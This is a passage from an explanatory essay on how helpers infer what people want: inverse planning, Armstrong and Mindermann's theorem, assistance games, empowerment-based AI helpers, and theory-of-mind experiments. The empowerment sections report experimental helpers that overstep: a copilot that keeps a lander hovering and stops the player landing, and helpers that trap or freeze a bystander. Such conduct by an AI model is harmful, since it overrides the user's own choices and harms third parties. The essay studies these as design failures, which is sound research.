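To get P(actions | goal), the observer imagines someone with that goal and works out what she would do. Most methods assume that people usually choose the better option but sometimes slip, so that the chance of choosing an option is proportional to exp(its value). Suppose Mrs Okafor can't hear in restaurants, and cancelling is therefore worth 1.4 points more to her than going:

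P(she cancels) = exp(1.4) / (exp(1.4) + exp(0)) ≈ 0.8

If her hearing were the problem, she would almost certainly welcome her sister to her own flat, which is quiet, so the chance of seeing both actions is still about 0.8. If she were tired, she would probably turn down visits too, so the assistant puts the chance of both at 0.1. If she disliked her sister, he puts it at 0.05. Before seeing any of this, he gave tiredness a probability of 0.5, dislike 0.3 and hearing 0.2.

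tired: 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05
dislikes her sister: 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015
cannot hear in restaurants: 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16

Dividing each figure by their total, 0.225, gives probabilities of about 0.22, 0.07 and 0.71. Hearing started as the least likely explanation and is now the most likely, because it is the only one under which both actions make sense.

Psychologists have tested whether people's guesses about one another follow this pattern. As an algorithm, the pattern is calculative intelligence that uses a causal model at every step. The assistant has to know how noise affects her hearing and how trouble hearing affects her enjoyment of lunch. That knowledge lets him work out what she would probably do in situations where he has never seen her.

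The calculation compares only the explanations he has thought of. Perhaps Mrs Okafor can't afford restaurants and is ashamed to say so, which would explain her behaviour just as well as her hearing does. If he had split the 0.2 evenly between hearing and money, each would have ended at about 0.36, and more cancelled lunches would have left them equally likely. To tell them apart, he would have to try something new, such as offering to pay.

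Even if he is sure she can't hear, he doesn't know whether she needs a hearing aid, a quieter restaurant or more visits at home.

### Why behaviour cannot separate wants from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a more general limit. They describe a person as a reward function, *R*, which gives the value to her of each action in each situation, and a planner, *p*, which turns those values into behaviour and contains all her biases and mistakes.

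behaviour = *p*(*R*)

They then assume that the observer already knows what she would do in every situation. Even then, it can't work out what she wants from her behaviour alone. Her behaviour doesn't rule out any reward function, because for each one there is a planner that turns it into what she actually does. A planner that ignores the reward function and always produces her behaviour is enough to prove this.

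Choosing the simplest explanation does not rule out an absurd planner like this one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function together. They show that some absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be. One is that the person wants nothing and just behaves as she does. Another is that at every moment she wants to do exactly what she is doing. They also show that every sensible explanation has an opposite, in which she wants the reverse of everything and always picks the worst option. The opposite is about the same length because reversing both the reward function and the planner takes very little extra code.

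These results depend on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann have to assume a "reasonable" one, a term nobody has defined precisely. They also argue, without proving it, that the sensible explanation is more complicated than the absurd ones because it has to specify each bias and its strength. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Anyone inferring from these prices what the shoppers really thought the goods were worth would have to correct for this bias and for how its strength varied between goods.

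An observer doesn't need an absurd explanation to go wrong. Suppose that on any Sunday Mrs Okafor might go to the restaurant, stay at home alone or have her sister round. Here are two readings of her, with the value of each Sunday in points:

clear-sighted: restaurant 2, alone 4, sister's visit 6
anxious: restaurant 8, alone 4, sister's visit 6, but dread makes any outing look 6 points worse than it would be

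If she is clear-sighted, she avoids restaurants because she doesn't enjoy them. She needs company somewhere quiet, and the assistant should stop booking tables. If she is anxious, she would enjoy the restaurant more than anything else but expects it to be a 2, so she makes exactly the same choices. In that case she needs someone to encourage her to go.

If he talks her into going and she comes home smiling, most people would take that as evidence for the anxious reading. But someone who believed the clear-sighted reading could say she was being polite. To choose between them, he has to assume something about what her smiles mean.

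Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind "normative". They are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and observation alone cannot supply them. Because people constantly judge one another's wants and mistakes and often agree, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some of these assumptions. The agreement has limits, though. In a study they cite, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

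Mrs Okafor's friend may therefore still know what she wants, but the theorem shows that the friend relies on more than what she has seen Mrs Okafor do. Korinek and Balwit (2022) write in *Aligned with Whom?* that we can translate back and forth between a person's goals and her actions, but this is true only if we already know how she plans. They add that people's goals compete and shift, and may produce behaviour that fits no consistent set of values.

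A defender of contextual intelligence might say that it consists largely of these shared assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann lend this some support by comparing judgments of irrationality to social skills, which feel easy but are very hard to write down as an algorithm. But the friend could still hold such assumptions as part of an implicit model.

### Choices that people regret

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) adopts one normative assumption and works out its consequences for online platforms. Its example is a party guest who has eaten nearly all the crisps. The guest may have been hoping, while eating them, that somebody would take the bowl away, but the host might conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill it. Refilling a bowl of salad would probably have been fine.

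Kleinberg and colleagues model each person as having an impulsive self that reaches for the next item and a considered self that looks ahead. They treat the considered self's preferences as the person's real ones. When someone scrolls through videos, the considered self stays interested after each one with probability *q*. The impulsive self makes the person watch another with probability *p*, whether or not the considered self wants to. While the considered self is interested, each video is worth *v* to it on average, and every video takes time worth *W*.

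expected number of videos = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)
expected benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

Suppose that *v* is 1.5, *W* is 1, *q* is 0.8 and *p* is 0. The person watches 5 videos on average and gains 2.5 points. The platform then tries out two changes to its videos:

more interesting (*q* ≈ 0.83): 6 videos, benefit 3
harder to stop watching (*p* = 0.5): 6 videos, benefit 1.5

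Both changes lead people to watch one more video, but the first makes them better off and the second makes them worse off. A platform that cared only about its users' welfare couldn't tell the two apart from the length of their visits. If it kept making the videos harder to stop watching, visits would lengthen to 7.5 videos, when the benefit would reach zero. After that, people would suddenly stop coming.

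An assistant could make the same mistake with Mrs Okafor. If she watches television until one in the morning, he might conclude that she wants more programmes, when she would rather he reminded her to go to bed. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that a platform can learn a lot from even a little other data. He could ask her in the morning whether she was glad she had stayed up.

What she says in the morning is probably a better guide to her interests than what she did at night. But he still learns only what she wants after thinking about it, and people can stand by wants that harm them.

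### Staying uncertain and asking

One reply to these difficulties is that a helper should stay unsure of what the person wants and let her correct it. In 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed a framework for this called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, also known as an assistance game. A person and a machine both work towards the person's reward, but at the start only she knows what it is. Mirsky and colleagues point out that this makes teaching, learning and communication part of the problem the two must solve together. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) describes training AI systems on people's ratings as a special case in which people only supply information about the reward.

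Loosemore expected a sensible machine to treat its programmers' protests as a sign that its reasoning had gone wrong. In an assistance game, designers build in a similar response by giving the machine the aim of serving a reward it does not fully know, so that a protest is evidence about that reward. This gives the machine one part of caring as defined earlier, a readiness to correct its view of the person.

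The uncertainty also gives the helper a reason to ask. Suppose the assistant's response is worth 10 points to Mrs Okafor if it addresses the real cause of her cancellations and nothing if it addresses the wrong one. Asking her takes away 1 point, because she finds questions tiresome.

acting on his best guess: 0.71 × 10 = 7.1
asking first: 10 − 1 = 9

So he should ask, and keep asking in such cases until he is at least 90% sure. An assistant who treated his best guess as certain would see no point in asking.

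In practice, it is hard to know how often to ask. Mirsky and colleagues discuss a personal AI assistant that organises someone's week. It can probably move a routine appointment without checking but shouldn't cancel an important meeting. If it asks for confirmation too often, it isn't much use, but if it asks too rarely, it may do things the person never agreed to.

The calculation also assumed that Mrs Okafor would tell the truth. Suppose instead that if she can't hear, there is a 50% chance that she will be embarrassed and say she is tired. If she dislikes her sister, she will certainly say that she is tired, and if she is tired she will say so too. She tells the assistant that she is tired:

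P(cannot hear | says she is tired) = (0.71 × 0.5) / (0.71 × 0.5 + 0.07 + 0.22) ≈ 0.55

He will be wrong about two times in three if he takes her at her word. If he allows for embarrassment, he will still think her hearing is the most likely explanation, but he then needs a view about when and why she hides things. Her answers are also behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to them as much as to her cancellations.

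Assistance games also assume that the person knows her own reward. If McLeod is right that people learn even of their own needs by inference, Mrs Okafor may not realise how hard she strains to hear, and so may sincerely say that she is tired. The possibilities the helper considers must include the right one, and the helper needs a way to notice when her wants change. Ordinary carers face the same problems. Asking is usually better than guessing, but a helper that asks still needs a model of the person.

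### Helping without guessing the goal

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, propose that a helper can leave the person's goal out of account and increase her empowerment. In this literature, "empowerment" is a technical term for how much an agent's actions can affect what happens next. When actions have predictable results, it is the logarithm of the number of different futures the agent can bring about. Suppose that Mrs Okafor can get to four places from her flat while the lift is broken, and to eight once somebody repairs it:

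lift broken: log₂ 4 = 2 bits
lift working: log₂ 8 = 3 bits

A second door to the same garden would add nothing, because it leads to no new future. When results are partly a matter of chance, the definition uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing the agent's actions would reduce one's uncertainty about the outcome:

empowerment = the largest possible value of (uncertainty about the future − uncertainty about the future once the actions are known)

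Du and colleagues first tested this on a grid where blocks trapped a simulated person who was trying to reach a particular square. Only a helper could move the blocks, and it wasn't told which square she wanted. They compared a helper that maximised her empowerment with one that inferred her goal from her movements. The table gives the share of 100 trials in which she reached the square, with the average number of steps in successful trials in brackets.

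| Helper | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, including the right one | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.3) |
| Infers the goal, treating every square as a candidate | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Maximises empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.8) |
| Knows the goal | 100% (4.1) | 100% (1.91) |

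When the list of possible goals was short and included the right one, the person reached her goal in fewer steps with the helper that inferred it. When the list was long or left out the right goal, that helper sometimes put a block on the square she wanted. She then waited beside it, and because she had stopped moving, the helper learned nothing more about her goal. The helper that didn't infer goals would have moved the block to give her more room. Du and colleagues suggest combining the two methods.

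Twenty people then tested the idea in Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing site with three thrusters. A software copilot could override the player's controls but couldn't see where the site was. Calculating empowerment exactly would have taken too long, so at each moment the copilot simulated 10 random continuations and measured how widely the lander's final positions varied. Players landed successfully 33% of the time with this copilot and 17% with one trained without the empowerment bonus. They also agreed more strongly that it made parts of the task easier. They rated their own control higher too, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of questions.

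The copilot mostly helped by keeping the lander steady. When Du and colleagues gave empowerment too much weight, the copilot kept the lander hovering and stopped the player from landing, because a lander can go anywhere while it hovers but not after it lands.

### Larger tasks and language models

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, developed a version for more complicated surroundings. They measure how much the person's actions matter given how she actually behaves, instead of how much they could matter if she acted differently. They call this effective empowerment. Suppose Mrs Okafor decides to go out on half of all afternoons. When she does, she manages to reach the garden 90% of the time, and when she doesn't, she stays in. She is therefore in the garden on 45% of afternoons. For each afternoon that she gets there, her decision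 counts for

log₂(0.9 / 0.45) = 1 bit

If the assistant wheeled her to the garden every afternoon whatever she decided, the chance would be 100% with or without her decision, and log₂(1/1) is 0. She would spend more time in the garden, but her decisions would no longer affect whether she was there.

To estimate this quantity, Myers and colleagues train one neural network to predict future states from the current state and the actions of both the person and the helper, and another to predict them from the same inputs without the person's action. The difference between the two predictions measures how much the person's action affects future states, and the helper learns to make that difference large.

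They tested the method on harder versions of the grid and on Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare dishes together. The program playing the human cook imitated human players. The scores in three kitchens were as follows:

| Helper | Asymmetric Advantages | Coordination Ring | Cramped Room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myers and colleagues' method | 72.0 | 8.4 | 91.3 |
| Infers the cook's reward | 60.3 | 6.0 | 39.2 |
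| Du and colleagues' method | 36.7 | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Acts at random | 59.4 | 6.0 | 69.3 |

The new method did best in all three kitchens. But the helper that inferred rewards was not a strong example of inference, since a helper that acted at random did about as well in two of the kitchens and much better in the third. In one game, the new helper waited for the cook to put an onion into an empty pot, then followed the cook's lead and added another to the same pot, although a second pot was nearly full and closer to done.

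Myers and colleagues also prove that, over a long enough period, effective empowerment sets a minimum for the person's average reward. The proof assumes that she chooses better actions more often, that any state is eventually reachable, and that her possible goals are spread evenly over all states. The average covers every goal she might have had, so the minimum is not guaranteed for the goal she actually has. Real people's goals are also not spread evenly, as the proof assumes they are.

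Ellis and colleagues applied the idea to language models that suggest code as a programmer types. Their assistant learns to write the parts that are easy to predict and to stop when there is a real choice to make. A language model estimates the probability of each successive piece of a program, and each training example ends before the product of these probabilities falls below a threshold. If the threshold is 0.8 and the first two pieces have probabilities of 0.95 and 0.9, the example can include both, since their product is about 0.86. If the next piece has a probability of 0.5, the product falls to about 0.43, and the assistant learns to leave that piece to the programmer.

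When another language model played the programmer, one assistant trained in this way more than doubled the share of problems solved, compared with the best alternative. Ellis and colleagues then ran a study with 18 people, using a much lower threshold of about 6%. They compared the assistant with the same model without the training, which was limited to short suggestions. Most participants (78%) said they would rather use the trained assistant. Participants accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the other's, and later deleted less of what they had accepted from it.

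The trained assistant made fewer suggestions, and they were about half as long, so some participants may simply have liked being interrupted less. The study supports leaving decisions to the programmer, but it can't show that this works better than inferring her goal, because it didn't include an assistant that tried to infer it.

### What these helpers need to know

Du and colleagues' helpers use a causal model, although they do not need a model of the person's goals. Empowerment depends on how the future would differ if she acted differently, so estimating it requires predicting the effects of an intervention. On the grid, the helper simulated 1,000 sequences of moves and counted the different results, assuming that the person could step into any free square beside her. Myers and colleagues use no simulator, but their networks learn which futures follow from which actions. That is an implicit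 model, and the theorems about agents that pursue many goals suggest that something like this should appear.

The coding assistant comes closest to an exception. The probabilities used in its training describe what a programmer is likely to type next, not what her program will do. Ellis and colleagues justify using them by showing that, under some assumptions, the more predictable an action is, the lower the upper limit on how empowering it can be. But an unpredictable action may not be empowering either. A typing mistake, for example, is hard to predict, but being free to make it doesn't benefit the programmer.

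Someone also has to decide which futures count as different. On a raw count, a television with 256 channels gives Mrs Okafor 8 bits of empowerment, while the choice of whether to ring her sister gives her only 1 bit. A helper that used this count would buy the television before it mended the telephone. To avoid this, its designers could count only the differences that matter to her, but then they need to know something about what she values. Dreyfus's question about how a program finds the relevant facts therefore also applies to how a state is defined.

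### When more options do not meet a need

More options help most when a person is stuck and nobody knows what she is trying to do. Mrs Okafor probably needs a working lift whatever she wants to do outside. The grid experiments were similar, because the person had to get past the blocks to reach almost any goal.

People sometimes have to give up options to get what they need. Myers and colleagues point out that a couple who have a child have far fewer choices of holiday, and that nobody wants a machine to discourage people from having a child. If Mrs Okafor gave up her flat to live with her sister, she would lose many of her options but might be much happier. A helper that only maximised her options would try to prevent the move, as the copilot prevented the landing.

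Kleinberg and colleagues' guest is another difficult case, because taking the crisps away removes an option, yet the guest would be glad to lose it. Similarly, if Mrs Okafor asked an assistant to hide the television remote at eleven o'clock and he did, he would be following her wishes by limiting what she could do that night.

Helping the user may also harm someone else. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) added a bystander to the grid and trained helpers to serve only the user. Helpers that maximised the user's empowerment left the bystander with less empowerment than a randomly acting helper would have in 27% to 56% of layouts, depending on what the helper could do. For helpers that inferred the user's goal, the range was 49% to 96%. The 96% came from helpers that could freeze the bystander for three turns. Yang and colleagues suggest that these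 helpers treated the bystander's movements as noise that interfered with the user's goal. In other layouts, a helper left the bystander trapped in a corner, though it could easily have freed her, because freeing her would not have benefited the user.

When Yang and colleagues trained a helper to maximise the sum of both people's empowerment, the bystander did better in about half of the layouts where she had lost out before, but the user reached fewer goals. Mrs Okafor's sister could easily be a bystander who loses out. An assistant trying to keep Mrs Okafor's options open might ask her sister to leave every Sunday free in case Mrs Okafor wanted company.

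Finally, a person may be unable to use the options she has. Du and colleagues describe someone who wants to get down a hallway full of heavy objects. A robot could clear a path, or it could pick her up and carry her. They note that either might be right, depending on the circumstances. Clearing the path leaves her in control, which she may value a great deal. But if Mrs Okafor is exhausted, a clear path won't get her to bed, and a helper that considers only where she could go doesn't account for how tired she is.

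## Experiments on how people understand one another

A program can use inverse planning to work out what somebody wants, but people may do it quite differently. To find out how people do it, psychologists have measured where they look, how quickly they answer, what they get wrong and which abilities they lose after brain damage. Hardly any of these experiments are about needs. Most test whether someone can tell what another person believes, wants, feels or can see, which is easier to check than whether, for example, a quiet room would be good for that person.

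### Keeping track of beliefs spontaneously

Psychologists usually test theory of mind with a story about a false belief. Sally puts a marble in a basket and goes out. While she is away, Ann moves the marble to a box. The experimenter then asks the child where Sally will look for the marble when she comes back. Four-year-olds typically say the basket, but most three-year-olds say the box, because that is where the marble is.

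A child has to understand the question, reason about Sally and put the answer into words. Onishi and Baillargeon (2005), in *Do 15-Month-Old Infants Understand False Beliefs?*, looked for signs that much younger children keep track of beliefs without prompting. If they do, keeping track of beliefs can't require explicit calculation. 56 infants watched an actor hide a toy slice of watermelon in a green box. In one version, the toy then slid into a yellow box while the actor couldn't see. She came back and reached into one of the boxes.

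Infants tend to look longer at things they don't expect. In one experiment, an actor left a toy in a green box and didn't see it move to a yellow one. Infants looked longer when she then reached into the yellow box than when she reached into the green one. When she had watched the toy move, they looked longer when she reached into the green box. Two further versions of the experiment made it unlikely that the infants simply expected her to reach for the toy's real location or to repeat her last action.

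Onishi and Baillargeon concluded that 15-month-olds understand, in a rudimentary way, that people act on beliefs which may be wrong. They also considered a simpler explanation, that infants have learned to expect people to look for things where they last saw them. But this rule connects what a person has seen with what that person will do, so infants who could apply it to new scenes would have a small causal model, even if it included nothing about beliefs.

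*Mindblind eyes* (Senju, Southgate and colleagues, 2009) examined whether adults could reason about other people's beliefs without tracking them spontaneously. The study tested 19 adults with Asperger syndrome, a diagnosis then given to some autistic people with fluent language, and 17 neurotypical adults of similar age and IQ. Everyone with Asperger syndrome passed the standard false-belief tests.

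The participants then watched a film in which a puppet put a ball in one of two boxes while an actor looked on. When she turned away, the puppet moved the ball to the other box and then removed it altogether. Two windows lit up and a chime sounded, which the participants had learned to take as a sign that she was about to reach through one of the windows. An eye tracker recorded how long they looked at each:

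looking score = (time on the correct window − time on the wrong window) / time on both

The correct window was above the box where the actor wrongly thought the ball was. Neurotypical adults scored 0.42 on average, so they spent about 71% of the time on the correct window. The Asperger group averaged almost exactly 0, so as a group it showed no preference.

People in the Asperger group could work out what somebody believed when asked, but they didn't seem to anticipate what the woman in the film would do. This is nearly the opposite of what critics of calculation usually describe. Senju and colleagues suggest that the group had learned to solve false-belief problems by explicit reasoning. If asked, an assistant like this might correctly say what Mrs Okafor thinks her sister is cross about, yet not notice Mrs Okafor reacting to it over lunch.

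The evidence from first glances alone is weaker. Of the neurotypical adults, 13 out of 17 glanced first at the correct window, compared with 8 out of 19 in the Asperger group, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. If the 17 neurotypical adults had glanced at random, a split at least as uneven as 13 to 4 would occur about 5% of the time. If one of those 13 people had glanced the other way, the figure would have been 14%.

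### A quick system and a flexible one

If infants can track false beliefs, it is puzzling that three-year-olds give the wrong answer about Sally. Apperly and Butterfill, in *Do humans have two systems to track beliefs and belief-like states?* (2009), suggest an explanation based on how people deal with numbers. Infants can keep track of up to three objects without counting. After seeing three things go into a box, they tend to reach in three times, but after seeing four, they tend to reach in only once. Adults have a similar limit when they have no time to count. Exact arithmetic with larger numbers depends on a slower ability that children take years to learn.

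Apperly and Butterfill propose that people likewise have a slow, flexible system for reasoning about beliefs and a quick system that tracks something simpler. Reasoning about beliefs takes effort because many causes can interact. In their example, a woman reaches for the salt because she has seen white grains, taken them for sugar and decided to sweeten her pie. Nothing limits in advance what might be relevant to such an explanation, which is the difficulty Dreyfus raised about facts in general.

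The quick system could use what they call "registration". A person registers an object at a place if she last came across it there. When she wants the object, she goes to that place. Infants could pass the watermelon test by tracking registrations, without understanding what a belief is.

The two ideas make different predictions when a mistake is about what an object is instead of where it is. Low, Apperly and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive Architecture of Belief Reasoning in Children and Adults*, describe an experiment with a robot that is blue on one side and red on the other. An actor who likes blue things sees what looks like a blue robot go into a box, then what looks like a red one come out and go into another box. She should think the blue robot is still in the first box. When researchers asked where she would look, four-year-olds and most adults answered correctly. But their eyes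 went to the second box, where the robot was, as registration would predict.

Low and colleagues also discuss a rival account, in which children have a single system for understanding beliefs from very early in life. On this account, three-year-olds fail the Sally test because it overloads them to choose between two answers and hold back what they themselves know.

In both accounts, the quick process uses models. Low and colleagues state that the two systems use different models of the mind. Registration carries information about what would happen if things were different. For example, if the actor had turned round in time to see the toy move, she would go to the other box.

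Apperly and Butterfill allow one exception. A fencer may at first have to work out what an opponent expects before deciding when to feint. With enough practice, seeing the opponent move may trigger the right response without any inference about beliefs. This is close to Dreyfus's skilled coping, but it can only happen in situations the fencer has practised.

### Attempts to repeat the results

Other researchers have had trouble repeating the infant experiments. *Replications of implicit theory of mind tasks with varying representational demands* (Powell, Hobbs and colleagues, 2018) reports two looking-time experiments based on the watermelon test and similar tests, with considerably larger samples of infants aged about 18 months and some changes to the procedure. The infants looked about equally long wherever the actor reached, as if they had no clear idea of what someone with a false belief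 would do.

Powell and colleagues had more success with an experiment in which infants could help. A woman put a toy tiger in a box and left the room. Somebody moved the tiger to a second box and locked both boxes. When the woman came back and tugged at the lid of the first box, 59 of the 94 infants (63%) went to the box that contained the tiger. They may have understood that she didn't know where the tiger was, without grasping that she thought it was still in the first box. But Powell and colleagues didn't test what infants would do if the woman knew that the first box was empty, so the result doesn't show how much her ignorance mattered.

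The results from the film of the puppet and the ball have been harder to replicate. Victoria Southgate, Atsushi Senju and Gergely Csibra first showed it to toddlers in a 2007 experiment with only 20 participants. Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues (2018) reported a close replication with 78 toddlers and 115 adults in *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity*. They had to exclude 61 of the toddlers under the original rules, mostly because the toddlers hadn't looked at the correct window in a practice trial in which the actor had seen everything. Only 6 of the remaining 17 looked at the correct window first in the real test, as did 36 of the remaining 54 adults. Schuwerk and colleagues did not test autistic adults.

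Most of these toddlers did not anticipate the actor's movements even when her belief was true, so the film could hardly show whether they understood a false one. *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)* (2021) reached the same conclusion from tests of 160 toddlers, although two of the original researchers took part. It adds that the failure is not evidence that toddlers lack theory of mind. Dörrenberg, Rakoczy and Liszkowski (2018) tried four measures on 66 two-year-olds and could not reproduce the earlier results for either anticipatory looking or spontaneous communication.

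The largest test comes from ManyBabies, a consortium of laboratories that run the same experiment together. Its second project tested an easier question, whether people's eye movements distinguish an actor who knows where something is from one who doesn't. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 703 adults made this distinction, but the 521 toddlers did not make it in the way the researchers had predicted. The project has not yet tested false beliefs. Renée Baillargeon, who ran the watermelon experiment, is one of the paper's authors.

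Even in adults, spontaneous tracking of false beliefs is less well established than spontaneous tracking of ignorance. *Is implicit Theory of Mind real but hard to detect?* describes two experiments that failed to reproduce earlier results, even with increasingly realistic scenes. Overall, the evidence that people can follow what others know without deliberate reasoning is fairly good for adults but weak for toddlers.

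### Why small samples and looking times mislead

Onishi and Baillargeon tested eight groups of seven infants, and such small groups can make an effect look much bigger than it is. Suppose toddlers really look at the correct window first 60% of the time. In an experiment with 20 toddlers, the result is statistically significant only if at least 15 of them (75%) get it right or at least 15 get it wrong.

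P(at least 15 out of 20 are correct) ≈ 0.13

So about seven in eight experiments would miss the effect, and the eighth would find a success rate of at least 75%. If journals mainly published the successes, readers would think the effect was strong, and most attempts to repeat the finding with a similar sample would fail. This calculation can't show whether the early findings were exaggerated or simply wrong.

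Looking time is also difficult to interpret, because an infant may look longer at something that is surprising, new, interesting or confusing. Researchers also have to decide which infants to leave out. Onishi and Baillargeon excluded 14, including four whose looking times were far above the average for their group. There may have been good reasons, but with only seven infants in each group, a few exclusions can make a large difference to the results.

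Infants who respond as predicted may not be thinking about a particular person's mind. Burnside, Neumann and Poulin-Dubois (2020), in *Infants Generalize Beliefs Across Individuals*, repeated the watermelon test with 16-month-olds but replaced the actor with a new person before the final reach. The infants seemed to expect the newcomer to act on the first actor's belief, although she could not have known where the toy had been. An assistant who made this mistake would expect Mrs Okafor's sister to know about the hearing trouble because Mrs Okafor knows.

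### Inferring a goal or recognising a pattern

In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (2017), Chris Baker and colleagues tested whether adults' judgments about others follow inverse planning. In their main experiment, fewer than 20 people watched simple animations of a hungry student looking for lunch. Three food trucks (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican) sometimes come to his campus, but it has only two parking spaces for them, and a building hides one of the spaces from him. In one animation, he can see the Korean truck but walks past it to look round the corner. He finds the Lebanese truck there and goes back to the Korean one.

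Most people conclude that the student wanted Mexican food and hoped to find it round the corner, even though the Mexican truck never appears. Across many animations, a computer model that used inverse planning very closely matched people's average ratings of what the student wanted, and matched their ratings of what he had believed reasonably well. Simpler models matched people less well, including one that assumed the student always knew which trucks were there and one that considered only how he moved.

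These results support the view that people use a causal model of how beliefs and desires lead to actions. They don't show that anybody did the calculation, because each person gave ratings on a scale, and the average of many ratings can follow a formula even if no single person's ratings do. The researchers also asked people directly about the student's wants and beliefs, so the experiment doesn't show what people would have noticed about him without being asked.

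Manasi Malik and Leyla Isik (2023), in *Relational visual representations underlie human social interaction recognition*, showed that at least some social judgments don't require inverse planning. Their participants judged whether two animated shapes were being friendly, neutral or hostile to each other. Malik and Isik trained a neural network with no explicit model of goals or physics on visual information alone, such as where the shapes were, how they moved and which were touching. The network predicted people's judgments about as well as an inverse-planning model, and much better than a similar network without information about relations between the shapes. It also worked on films of real people.

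When inverse planning matches human judgments, this doesn't prove that people plan in reverse, because a simpler method may match them too. But participants in the two experiments judged different things. Telling friendly from hostile is closer to what Shaun Gallagher means by direct perception, while explaining why the student walked past a truck requires considering what he couldn't see. A stranger at the next table might make the first kind of judgment, seeing from two sisters' posture that they get on well, without having any idea that one of them can't hear.

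Malik and Isik's network also learned from examples that people had already labelled, so it relied on those people's understanding. It may have an implicit model, as the robot-arm agent in *Inverting the Bellman Equation* did after learning only expected rewards. Researchers could test this by changing the circumstances, for example by replacing the building on the student's campus with a glass one, so that he could see which truck was there without walking round the corner. Someone with a causal model should then interpret the same walk differently, but a system that had only learned which movements go with which labels might not.

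### Toddlers who help

Recognising what someone is trying to do does little for them unless somebody acts on it. In *Altruistic Helping in Human Infants and Young Chimpanzees* (2006), Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello tested whether toddlers would help. They put 24 toddlers aged 18 months in ten situations where an adult had a problem. In one, he dropped a clothes peg while hanging up washing and tried unsuccessfully to reach it. In another, he bumped into the closed doors of a cabinet while carrying a stack of magazines. He didn't offer a reward or thank the toddlers for helping.

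Of the 24 toddlers, 22 helped at least once, usually within seconds and before the experimenter had mentioned his problem. In a control version, he threw the peg on the floor on purpose, and toddlers were much less likely to pick it up, so they weren't just fond of handing things over. Three young chimpanzees also helped when a familiar keeper couldn't reach something, but not reliably in the other situations. Warneken and Tomasello later found that many 14-month-olds will hand over objects that are out of reach but rarely help with harder problems.

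An 18-month-old is very unlikely to list the adult's options and compare them, so this is good evidence that some helping doesn't require explicit calculation. But helping may still require a causal model. A toddler who opens a cabinet for a man whose hands are full of magazines seems to know that the closed doors are in his way and that opening them will let him put the magazines inside.

The man's needs in these experiments were also unusually easy to see. He wanted the peg and was visibly reaching for it, so he needed it in what Wiggins calls the instrumental sense. The toddlers didn't have to work out that the man would be better off without it, or that he needed something he hadn't thought of. We also can't be certain why the toddlers helped. They may have been moved by his difficulty, but they may also have enjoyed joining in.

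In 2007, Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom reported that babies prefer a puppet that helps another puppet to one that hinders it. Margoni and Surian reviewed the studies that followed and found signs that researchers had left failed experiments unpublished. ManyBabies then repeated the experiment with 567 babies in 37 laboratories, and PsyPost's *Are babies moral blank slates?* reports that the babies showed no preference for the helper. These experiments test how babies judge others, so the result doesn't cast direct doubt on the finding that toddlers help.

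### Knowing what someone feels and being moved by it

Mrs Okafor's nephew knows that she is lonely but is not moved by it. In *Two systems for empathy* (2009), Simone Shamay-Tsoory and colleagues looked for this separation between knowing and being moved in patients with brain damage. They distinguished cognitive empathy, working out what another person thinks or feels, from emotional empathy, responding to another person's feelings with feelings of one's own.

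One group of patients had damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the front of the brain, and another had damage to the inferior frontal gyrus, which is further to the side. The researchers compared these groups, each with only about ten patients, with patients who had damage elsewhere in the brain and with healthy people. The ventromedial group did worse on tests of cognitive empathy, including stories about what one person thinks another believes, but their emotional empathy was largely preserved. The inferior frontal group could follow the stories but reported less emotional empathy and were worse at recognising emotions.

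This pattern, in which one group has trouble with only the first task and another group with only the second, is called a double dissociation. It is more informative than a single dissociation, which might arise only because one task is harder. Suppose both kinds of empathy used the same mental capacity, and that following a story about beliefs took 70% of it while responding to a sad face took 40%. A patient with half the capacity left would fail to follow the story but still respond to the face. No amount of damage would leave someone able to follow the story but unable to respond to the face. If some patients show this second pattern, the two tasks must depend on at least partly different capacities.

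A double dissociation doesn't show that either process works without a causal model. A traveller could lose either her street map or her railway map and keep the other, but both are maps. Two separable processes can even rely on the same model. What the assistant knows about noise and hearing could help him predict that Mrs Okafor will cancel, and also make him wince when he sees her straining to listen. If a head injury stopped him wincing, he might still make the prediction using the same knowledge.

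The eye-tracking experiments once seemed to provide another double dissociation. Toddlers too young to answer the Sally question appeared to anticipate what someone with a false belief would do, while the adults with Asperger syndrome answered the question correctly but did not anticipate the person's action. Without the toddler result, the comparison no longer shows that each ability can occur without the other.

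Shamay-Tsoory and colleagues measured emotional empathy with a questionnaire, but people with damage to the front of the brain may not describe themselves accurately. Sharing someone's feelings also isn't the same as caring about that person. A nurse can look after a frightened patient well without being frightened, and somebody who finds other people's distress unbearable may leave the room. The results suggest that a person can understand a situation normally and feel less about it, but they don't show that such patients are indifferent to what others need.

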